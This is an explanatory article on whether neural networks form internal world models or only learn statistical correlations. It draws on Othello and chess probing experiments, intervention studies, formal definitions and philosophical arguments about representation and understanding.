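# Do neural networks develop internal world models or only statistical correlations? The evidence from probing and interpretability

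## What is the dispute, and how can anyone look inside a network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting what comes next in a text. Researchers disagree about what a network learns this way. It may learn only surface statistics, meaning regularities in which items occur together or follow one another. Or it may also form a world model, an internal representation of the state of whatever produces the data, such as the position on a game board or the layout of a city. Some researchers use "world model" only for something more demanding, such as a simulator, but most experiments concern representations of a state.

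### Legal moves without a board

The disagreement is easiest to see in a small case. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, such as E3, D3, C5. The network received these as 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square except the four filled at the start. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board, that B4 and C4 are neighbours, or that discs have colours.

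After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's first choice of next move in unseen games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then tested whether the network had simply memorised games. They removed every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four Othello allows, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate was 0.02%. Memorised games cannot explain that result, although some positions that follow the missing opening can also be reached through other sequences of moves, so not all the positions were new.

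Whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of discs all over the board, and a single move can flip discs from one colour to the other along several lines at once. The network might have learned many patterns in the transcripts, such as which openings are common and that corner squares tend to be filled late, or it might keep track of the position.

### The positions in the dispute

The sceptical argument predates the Othello experiment and concerns language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) separate form, the observable marks and sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent it conveys. Intents are about things outside language. A pure language model is trained only on form, so in their view it cannot learn the intent side of that relation from any amount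 of text.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the conversation, and eventually cuts the line and answers in place of one speaker. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object. They also cite experiments on BERT, a Google language model of the time. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance once researchers added examples that stopped particular words from predicting the answer.

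A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this position its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world". They called a language model a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely the forms are to combine. "Stochastic" means governed by chance.

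The opposing view is that predicting text well seems to require representing the world behind it. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who says that text "is actually a projection of the world" and that a network learning to predict it comes to represent more and more of that world. Earlier work gave this view some support. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess transcripts and found that its predictions were consistent with tracking the board, but they did not look for a representation of the board inside the network. Li and colleagues looked inside their Othello network and concluded that it represented the board position and used that representation.

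Kenneth Li illustrated the reasoning with a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves and begins to call legal moves of its own. The friends find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. One of them rearranges the seeds while the crow is distracted, and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li concludes that the crow relies on more than surface statistics, but he declines to say whether it understands anything. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, went further in *Does AI Understand the World?* He called the Othello work "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" and was comfortable saying that such models understand the world to some extent.

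The two camps are partly arguing about different things. A list of Othello moves completely determines the board position, and a short program can compute it, so the data contains everything the network needs. Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text contains the thing that the word "coconut" refers to. A network could therefore represent the Othello board perfectly and still lack meaning in their sense. It would nonetheless be a counterexample to the idea that a network trained only to predict sequences can learn nothing more than how to stitch sequences together.

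Some parts of the sceptics' case have also held up better than others. Contributors to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recall the 2020 paper's claim that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", which models have long since managed. The argument from the definition of meaning does not depend on such forecasts, but it does not cover systems that learn from more than form, such as from photographs paired with text, and many of the leading models now do. Mitchell cites a 2022 survey in which researchers on language processing split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

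A middle view is that a network can contain both partial models and shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel. For example, when a 2024-era Claude model added 36 and 59, some of its internal computations estimated the sum at about 92 while others worked out the final digit, and together they gave 95. They also cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who removed selected components from a model and found that it lost much of its ability to recite text word for word but largely kept its ability to reason logically. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, takes seriously the possibility that large "bags of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover a few cases, produce behaviour that looks as if it came from a world model. She suspects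 that people use a mixture too, though with far less capacity for narrow rules. If this view is right, one has to ask which mechanisms a given network uses on a given task, because it makes little sense to ask whether networks in general have world models.

### Why ability does not settle it

A network's abilities are limited evidence of how it works, because different internal processes can produce the same output. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which the company's model Claude had helped to find. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This level of ability rules out the crudest explanations, such as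 a stored table of answers, but it does not reveal which internal process produced the output.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) introduces the problem with an example from astronomy. Kepler's laws accurately predicted where the planets would appear. Decades later, Newton's theory of gravitation did the same and also applied to cannonballs and tides. Someone who saw only an accurate table of planetary positions couldn't tell which of the two had produced it. Mitchell describes a medical example, a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on pictures like those in its training set, partly because the malignant ones more often included a ruler. Unusual inputs can expose a shortcut like that, and the missing quarter of Othello games was a test of this kind. Such tests rule out explanations one at a time, so researchers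 have to look inside a network to find out what it does instead.

### How a transformer makes a prediction

The Othello network is a small transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and moves in the Othello network. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable, repeating this across millions of sequences. Researchers test the network on sequences not used in training, because it can score well on its training sequences by storing those sequences.

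The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add something to it. The Othello network uses 512 numbers per token and eight layers. The running total at a given position is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the total rather than replace it, Beckmann and Queloz treat it as a shared workspace that early layers write to and later layers read from.

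A layer works in two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. It computes how well the current position matches each earlier one, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector. If "mud" and "fish" appear earlier in a sentence, attention can shift the vector for "bank" towards the riverbank meaning and away from the financial one. Attention cannot use later positions, because during training they contain the answer the model has to predict. The second step, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It combines the numbers in that position's vector, suppresses combinations that are too weak, and adds the result back to the vector.

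After the last layer the network has to turn a vector into a prediction. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of weights. The network multiplies the final vector by that list, number by number, and adds up the products to get a raw score *z* for the token. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*(token *i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … )

A network's activations are all the numbers it computes as it processes an input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations differ for each input. If a network tracks a board that changes with every move, the current position must be in the activations, and any general rules for updating it must be in the weights.

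### Reading a property with a probe

Nobody labels the 512 numbers, and a property such as the colour of a square might not correspond to any single number. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a chosen property from the network's activations. They train the probe separately from the network. Suppose a network's vector had only two numbers, and a researcher recorded it in four games and noted the true colour of one square each time.

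| Colour of the square | First number | Second number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| White | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Black | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Black | 3 | 5 | −2 |

Neither number is enough by itself, since a 3 in either column can go with either colour. The difference between them separates the cases perfectly. In general a linear probe computes a weighted sum,

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*,

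where the *x*'s are the activations and the probe's training finds the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Here *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0, and a positive score means white. The test comes with activations the probe has not met before. If a fifth game gives the vector (4, 1), the score is 3 and the probe predicts white. When such predictions are reliably right, the property is decodable from the activations. For the real network Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty, and they tried both linear probes and more flexible ones.

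### Changing the prediction with an intervention

Even if a property can be decoded from a network's activations, the network may not use it. To find out, researchers intervene by changing the activations in the middle of a run and checking whether the output changes as it would if the network used that property.

We can return to the vector (4, 1) and suppose that move A is legal if the square is white and move B if it is black. Suppose also that the final layer uses the first number as the score for A and the second as the score for B. The scores are then 4 and 1, and softmax gives A a probability of about 95%. Moving the vector three steps against the probe's direction gives (4, 1) − 3 × (1, −1) = (1, 4). The probe's score drops from 3 to −3, which indicates a black square. The scores for the moves also swap, so the probability of about 95% now goes to B, the legal move for a black square.

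A second network could have the same activations but a different final layer, one that scores A by the sum of the two numbers and B by half that sum. The scores are 5 and 2.5 both before and after the change, so A gets about 92% each time. The probe reads the colour as accurately as it did in the first network, even though the second network's prediction does not depend on the colour.

Li and colleagues gave the Othello network a partial game, changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one chosen square, and let the remaining layers run. They had to repeat the change at successive layers because attention kept bringing back information from earlier moves, whose activations they had not changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

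The Othello test is demanding because the rules of the game determine, before anyone runs the network, which moves become legal or illegal when one disc is flipped. A better-known intervention from 2024, recounted by Beckmann and Queloz, was less demanding. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge. The direction clearly affects the output, but almost any fixation on bridges would have counted as success.

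## What would count as a world model inside a network?

Probes and interventions can show whether a network has a world model only if the term is clearly defined, and researchers use it for very different things. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), there is still no universally accepted definition. Some researchers use the term for video generators that produce realistic footage without modeling actions, others for the part of a game-playing program that predicts what each move will lead to. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), three of the researchers behind the Othello experiment, had seen heated arguments in which it was unclear what people were disagreeing about. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* they proposed a definition that experiments can test. They limited it to representations inside a network and kept its requirements to a minimum.

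### Two routes to the same description

A network turns an input X into an output Y. The input comes from some world W, through an observation function α that turns a state of the world into data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cut the network in two at some layer. The part before the cut, f₁, computes an internal state Z from the input, and the part after it, f₂, computes the output from Z:

W —α→ X —f₁→ Z —f₂→ Y

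A world model M is a simplified description of W that can be reached in two ways. A modelling function φ₁ goes straight from the world to the description, while another function, g, reads the description off the internal state. The network contains the world model if both give the same result for every state of the world *w*:

φ₁(*w*) = g(f₁(α(*w*)))

Both φ₁ and g must also come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance.

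Their worked example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to match the best methods of the time at predicting whether a review was positive or negative. The same scheme fits the Othello network.

| Symbol | Review network | Othello network |
|---|---|---|
| W | Customers, including their moods | A game in progress |
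| α | Writing and collecting reviews | Writing down the moves |
| X | The text of a review | The list of moves |
| Z | The network's activations | The activations at one layer |
| Y | A prediction of the next character | A prediction of the next move |
| M | The writer's sentiment | The state of each square |
| φ₁ | A person labels the sentiment | A person looks at the board |
| g | Reading off one neuron | A probe |

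Suppose a customer is furious about a kettle and writes a review. A person labels the customer's sentiment as negative, and when the network processes the review, one of its neurons takes a low value. If that neuron's value matches the label across many reviews, the network contains a model of the writer's sentiment. In practice, the labeller has only the text to go on, so the label is a proxy for what the customer felt.

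Without the restriction to simple functions, almost any network would qualify. The early layers of the Othello network still carry the list of moves, so if g could be any program, it could replay the game from that list and compute the position itself. Researchers therefore usually limit g to a weighted sum, a single neuron or a very small network. Simplicity is harder to define for φ₁, because nobody can write down the real world as a mathematical object. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg settle for descriptions that a person can reasonably understand, and they admit that this class is vague.

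They also accept approximate agreement between the two routes, since real networks are rarely perfect. Agreement well above chance but far from complete counts as evidence of a world model that explains only part of what the network does. The rest may come from miscellaneous rules of thumb.

### Ruling out trivial cases

An internal state can match the world because the input already matched it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same description. A model of a tic-tac-toe board fails this condition. The first player's marks are on the squares named in the odd-numbered moves and the second player's are on those named in the even-numbered moves, so a weighted sum over the transcript recovers the whole board. A probe could therefore recover the board from a network that merely passed its input along.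 This shortcut doesn't work in Othello, because later moves flip earlier discs.

The input to a network can already contain a linear model of some geography. If we count how often each word in a large body of text appears near every other word, each word gets a long list of counts. Standard ways of compressing these lists place the words so that roughly the same step leads from any country to its capital, even though nothing has processed a sentence. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore say that more work would be needed to show that the linear representations of places and dates found in language models are learned in their sense. They add that finding such a pattern in the uncompressed lists proves little, because with so many numbers per word some weighted sum will fit almost anything. The pattern is interesting because it survives compression.

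Their other example comes from a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. The state of a swinging pendulum consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed. Suppose a network receives only a series of angles, learns to predict the next one, and also encodes the speed. The difference between two successive angles already gives the approximate speed, so encoding it is less of a discovery than it seems. Takens proved more generally that if the state of a smoothly changing system consists of *n* numbers, then under mild conditions 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity (five for the pendulum) are enough to reconstruct a copy of the whole system. The copy may be bent or stretched, but no two states merge.

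A world model is also unremarkable if it closely matches what the network was trained to output. For example, a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative will unsurprisingly encode sentiment in its activations. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function of the output yields it. The Othello board plausibly meets this condition, since two positions can differ in the colour of a disc and still allow exactly the same moves. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "emergent" often describes abilities that appear suddenly during training.)

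A world model can be learned and emergent even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. For a *causal* world model, the description M must therefore predict some aspect of the output that varies. Radford and colleagues tested this by holding the sentiment neuron at a fixed value while the network generated text. The reviews were negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. The neuron controls the tone but mostly doesn't determine the next character.

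The world model would be *causally complete* if M determined the entire output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT, but think it is possible for small artificial tasks. Othello with random moves might be such a task, because the network only has to predict which moves are legal, and the position and the player to move determine that.

Causal tests are harder in transformers. For the cut to work, everything that affects the output must pass through Z, so Z has to include the activations at every position in the sequence. The Othello experimenters edited only the last position, so they had to repeat the edit at several layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat the repeated edits as simultaneous interventions on several cuts, and suggest that a better method might succeed at a single layer.

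Finally, a world model is *local* if the match holds only for some states of the world. For example, a language model tuned on descriptions of a small, closed setting might track only that setting. The three researchers suspect that local models are the most anyone can expect to find in general-purpose systems.

These conditions exclude trivial cases, but a network can meet them while representing little about the world. One neuron that tracks a customer's mood is enough for a causal world model, which is far less than most people would expect from the term.

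### Predicting what an action would do

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model explicitly leaves out the ability to work out the results of actions. Many researchers consider that ability the whole point of a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea back to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, a world model normally predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

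*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adopts this meaning and contrasts it with representations of the state alone, such as those found in the Othello work. A world model in this sense estimates, with limited error, the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s′* when the agent does action *a*, for every *s*, *a* and possible *s′*. The Othello network could represent the board perfectly and still lack such a model, because it might work out each position afresh from the full list of moves without ever computing what a given move would do to a given board.

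Richens and colleagues proved that such estimates can be extracted from any agent that is good enough at reaching multi-step goals. The agent must choose between pairs of goals that cannot both be met, and its choices reveal which outcomes are more likely. If an agent handles sequences of 51 sub-goals optimally, the estimate for an event with a probability of one half is off by at most 0.1. They also proved that nothing useful can be extracted from agents that only pursue the immediate next state. The theorem concerns information in the agent's choices and leaves open how the agent stores it.

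Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, looked for the effects of actions inside a language model, Qwen3-4B. The model read about containers that were empty or held one of four colours, and about actions that emptied or filled them. For each action Yang fitted a map from the activations before the action to the activations after it:

A(*h*) = W*h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, W is a table of weights (not the world W above) and *b* is a fixed shift. If the model has a reusable representation of "fill with red", the map should also work for containers left out of the fitting, and applying two maps in a row should give the right result for two actions. At layer 28 of 36, a probe could read the container's state, and interventions on that state changed the output. But the action maps' predictions were off by about half the distance the activations moved, and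 none of the refitted maps passed the two-action test.

Suppose a green container is filled with red and then with blue. A probe might correctly read "blue" from the result of applying the two maps, even though that result is far from the activations the model produces. Reading the right colour is therefore weaker evidence than matching those activations. Yang's test succeeded on an artificial representation built to contain such maps, so it can detect them. But Yang studied only one language model, Qwen, and tested a limited range of maps, mainly of this kind, so Qwen could be representing actions in some other form.

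### Judging by behaviour alone

A quite different approach looks only at the network's outputs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. They say a network has recovered the world if, after any history, the continuations it would produce are exactly the valid ones. This can be tested by checking that the network allows the same continuations after histories that end in the same state, and that it gets the differences between valid continuations right when histories end in different states.

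Near-perfect prediction of valid next moves does not show that a network has recovered the world, although perfect prediction would guarantee it. Vafa and colleagues demonstrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions, even though it does not track the board at all. Two different half-empty boards allow the same moves until a column fills on one of them, so only a long sequence of moves can distinguish them.

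A program can meet this behavioural standard without meeting the internal one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention a program that plays tic-tac-toe from a lookup table. Suppose the table lists every possible sequence of moves, fewer than a million, with the legal continuations of each. If the squares are numbered, the sequences 1, 5, 9 and 9, 5, 1 lead to the same board. The table gives the same continuations for any two sequences that lead to the same board, so it passes the behavioural tests perfectly.

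Inside the program, however, the two sequences are unrelated entries, and nothing represents the board they share. Someone could label every entry with the correct board, but the labels would then hold that information, not the program. A probe trained on half of the entries would have no basis for working out the boards of the other half. The three researchers think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They care about internals because most arguments about world models are about how a system works and whether it will keep working on inputs unlike those in the test.

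A network can also pass a probe but fail behavioural tests. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes, and the networks' activations appeared to encode the taxi's location, but the networks failed the behavioural tests badly. An advantage of behavioural tests is that they don't require researchers to guess how a network might store the state, whereas a failed probe may only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong thing.

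### Resemblance that does some work

Long before language models, philosophers asked a similar question about what makes a brain state represent something. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies a popular answer based on structural correspondence, drawing on work by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Two things correspond structurally if the parts of one can be matched with the parts of the other so that relations are preserved. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, certain cells are each active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of activity corresponds to the layout of the rat's surroundings.

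Such correspondences are so common that they prove little by themselves. The system must also exploit the correspondence. First, later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. The slight differences in colour between a person's neurons might happen to match some pattern in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. Second, the match must help explain the system's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids does not help explain how well the frog catches flies.

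The requirement of success goes beyond the causal condition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, and it matters most for language models. A language model's activations for colour words roughly match the similarities between the colours. So does the way people use those words, so the model might be relying on the pattern in the words, with the match to real colours as a side effect.

Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital but correctly predicts what people write. Training on next-word prediction rewards only predicting what people write, while later training on human ratings can reward true answers. On this view, what a language model represents depends partly on how it was trained. Othello is an easier case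 because the position on the board determines which moves can legally appear in the transcripts.

### From a world model to understanding

Andrew Ng claimed that the Othello network has a world model and concluded that such systems understand the world to some extent. Whether this follows depends on what "understand" means. Beckmann and Queloz describe understanding as grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three kinds. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing, such as the many ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts and keeps those facts up to date. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them. They think the Othello network has state-of-the-world understanding. Their example of principled understanding, the highest kind, is a small transformer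 that first memorised sums in clock-like arithmetic and later solved new ones by treating numbers as rotations around a circle.

Beckmann and Queloz consider an objection based on climate models. A climate model may have no variable for the jet stream, although an expert could find it in the model's calculations, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. They reply that the Othello board can be read from the network in a simple form, and that changing the network's representation of the board changes its moves. This is a good answer to the charge that the board exists only for the observer, but it establishes understanding only for readers who already accept their account of understanding.

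Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that tracking states is not enough for understanding. They borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a vast network of dominoes tests whether a number is prime. In a test of 641, one domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can account for this by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes did not fall either. The real explanation is that 641 is prime, and tracking the dominoes, however closely, does not include that idea. Similarly, someone can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Someone can also picture electrons jumping between orbits without knowing that Niels Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

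Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that "641 is prime" could itself be one of the states in the model. They object that if any idea can count as a state, no failure of understanding could count against world models, and that the reply simply stipulates states that already contain the understanding. The first objection has less force against Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, because an experiment could show that a particular network does not encode primality in a simple form, or that its output does not depend on that encoding. The second objection stands, because the notion of a world model does not specify which states a system would need to understand something. Gupta and Pruthi deny only that having a world model amounts to understanding, not that AI systems can understand.

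Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that a representation has real content and that a system reasons with it, and asks what else follows. In Wu's example, two systems have the same correct map of six places and the same method of finding routes, so they answer every question about the map identically. Both then receive reports on which of the 15 possible connections exist in a new environment. One system draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No test on the original map could have revealed this difference.

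Applied to Ng's claim, Wu's argument supports the conclusion that the Othello network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, but not that the network could work out the rules of another game from examples. The network did learn its board representation from examples, but through training, which had ended before anyone probed it.

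## Does a network trained only on Othello moves hold the board?

Othello suits this kind of experiment because the board is hard to work out from the list of moves. In the sample game in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, the disc on D4 changes color twice in the first two moves. White starts with discs on D4 and E5, and Black with discs on E4 and D5. Black opens on C4, which traps the D4 disc between two black discs in the same row and turns it black. White replies on C3, which traps it between two white discs on a diagonal and turns it back to white. Black could then play D3 and turn it black again.

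| Move | Line that traps D4 | Colour of D4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | White |
| Black C4 | C4, D4, E4 | Black |
| White C3 | C3, D4, E5 | White |
| Black D3 | D3, D4, D5 | Black |

The transcript of this game is C4, C3, D3. D4 never appears in it, although the disc there changed colour three times. If White had replied with C5 or E3 instead of C3, both legal moves, the disc on D4 would have stayed black.

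A square is occupied once its name appears in the list of moves, so a weighted sum over the moves can compute occupancy, as Li and colleagues point out. Colour is harder because the effect of each move depends on the results of earlier moves. A white disc played on C3 turns D4 over only if D4 is black at that moment and an unbroken line of black discs leads through it to another white disc. In a weighted sum, a white disc on C3 would always add the same amount towards white for D4. The list also doesn't always show directly who played each disc, because a player with no legal move misses a turn and the network's 60 symbols do not include one for a pass.

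A short program can compute the board by replaying the moves in order. An eight-layer transformer cannot do this for a whole game. Each step would need the result of the previous step from an earlier layer, so a 60-move game would take about 60 layers. If the network computes the board, it must use another method.

### Random games and championship games

The Othello network has about 25 million weights. Each of its eight layers has eight attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel. Li and colleagues trained one copy on the 20 million random games and another on games by strong human players. The human games came from two online collections of 7,605 and 132,921 games. A fifth of them went into the test set, leaving about 112,000 for training.

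The top prediction of the network trained on human games was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on random games. The first network had far fewer games to learn from, and expert games also contain less information about the rules. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games do little to distinguish a terrible legal move from an illegal one, whereas random games eventually include every legal move.

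The 0.01% figure measures only how often the move the network rates most likely is illegal. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves. Averaged over 1,000 games, this total stayed low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. A program that drew its moves at random from the network's probabilities would therefore occasionally make an illegal move near the end of a game.

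### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes on each layer to classify squares as black, white or empty. The nonlinear probes were tiny networks that took weighted sums of the activations, set negative sums to zero and combined the results. The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe got wrong on examples held back from training. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

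| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, championship games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, random weights | Nonlinear, championship games | Nonlinear, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
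| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The best nonlinear probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, or about one square per board, while the best linear probe got about 13 squares per board wrong.

The columns for random weights come from an untrained network. Probes on it still had error rates well below 47%, because even random weights pass on some information about which moves have appeared. The nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one on this network. If it could work out the flips from traces of the moves, it should also have done well here. The drop in its error rate from about 26% on the untrained network to 1.7% on the trained one is therefore good evidence that training added something to the activations.

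Probe errors for the network trained on random games fall from layer to layer through the seventh, as one would expect if the network builds up the board gradually. They rise again in the eighth, just before the network makes its prediction. Li and colleagues also sorted the squares by how long each had been in its current state. Medium-sized probes did worse on squares that had just flipped and on squares that had stayed the same for many moves than on those in between. The network seems to take time to register a change and to lose track of some old ones.

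The network may also have learned the layout of the board. A probe assigns each square a direction in the space of activations. When the researchers plotted these directions and joined those of neighbouring squares, the result looked something like the board's grid. However, the untrained network gave a jumbled version of the same picture, so training cannot explain all of the resemblance.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

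The linear probes did badly because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. Li's team had labelled each square black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the network that Li's team had trained on random games and labelled each square mine, yours or empty from the point of view of the player to move. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to play and "yours" one move later.

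With the relative encoding, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer tested to 99.6% near the end, which is about one wrong square in every four boards. With the absolute encoding (black and white), a linear probe never got above 75%, because the same disc keeps switching between "mine" and "yours" and no fixed set of weights can account for the switch. The best nonlinear probe for the absolute encoding reached 98.7%, still below the linear probe for the relative encoding.

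In hindsight, the relative encoding suits the task, because the network predicts both players' moves and the rules are the same for both once the discs are labelled as one's own and the opponent's. A network that labelled discs as black or white would need two versions of every rule.

Nanda and colleagues also tested a network with random weights, and their probes got only 34–37% of squares right. A probe that always answered "empty" would do better, so the baseline from Li's team is more useful. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a stricter baseline, which is what one could predict from the placement of discs alone, without computing any flips. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, but the linear probe for mine and yours closed 92% of the gap between it and a perfect score.

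Other decodable information gives some idea of how the network computes the board. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention step and 98.9% immediately after it. This fits the method described earlier, in which attention collects the names of all the squares played so far. Some attention heads attend only to every second move, so they gather the moves of one player at a time.

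Linear probes could also identify the discs that the latest move had just flipped. Their F1 score, which falls when a probe misses flips or reports false ones, reached 97%. A program that replays the game would need this information to update the board after each move. The network has too few layers to replay the game, so it is unclear what it uses the information for, although changing it affects the predicted moves.

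### How small can the network be?

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained networks with one to eight layers and one or eight attention heads per layer on more than 20 million random games. The smallest, with one layer and one head, still chose a legal move in about 95% of 29,500 predictions.

In their eight-layer network, the accuracy of linear probes for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the sixth, almost the same as in the earlier work. Probes did about as well on the first layer of a one-layer network as on the first layer of a four- or eight-layer one. So even the smallest networks contain a rough representation of the board, with perhaps six of the 64 squares wrong. But interventions suggested that the one-layer networks do not use it to choose moves, while a network with four layers and one head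 does.

The difference between 91% and 99% therefore matters more than it may seem. Accuracy of 91% is easy to reach in a network that does not use the board. Only the additional accuracy in deeper layers needs a more elaborate explanation.

### Chess and the strength of the players

Random Othello games are artificial data, and the methods that worked well on a network trained on them gave poor results on the network trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human data set was too small. He trained networks on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the larger Othello collection.

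The chess networks read the game one character at a time, in ordinary notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". This notation gives the square a knight moved to, f3, but not the square it came from, so the network has to infer that. The smaller network had eight layers and 25 million weights, and the larger had 16 layers and 50 million. They chose legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. The larger one won 64% of its games, counting draws as half, against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level, which is rated about 1300. Memorised games cannot account for this, because in a sample of 100 games that the network played, every game had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

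A chess probe classifies each square into one of 13 categories: six types of piece for each side, or empty. Karvonen again labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", and his linear probes got the following results on games that were not in the training data for the networks or the probes.

| Network | Squares correct | Player skill correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
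| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |
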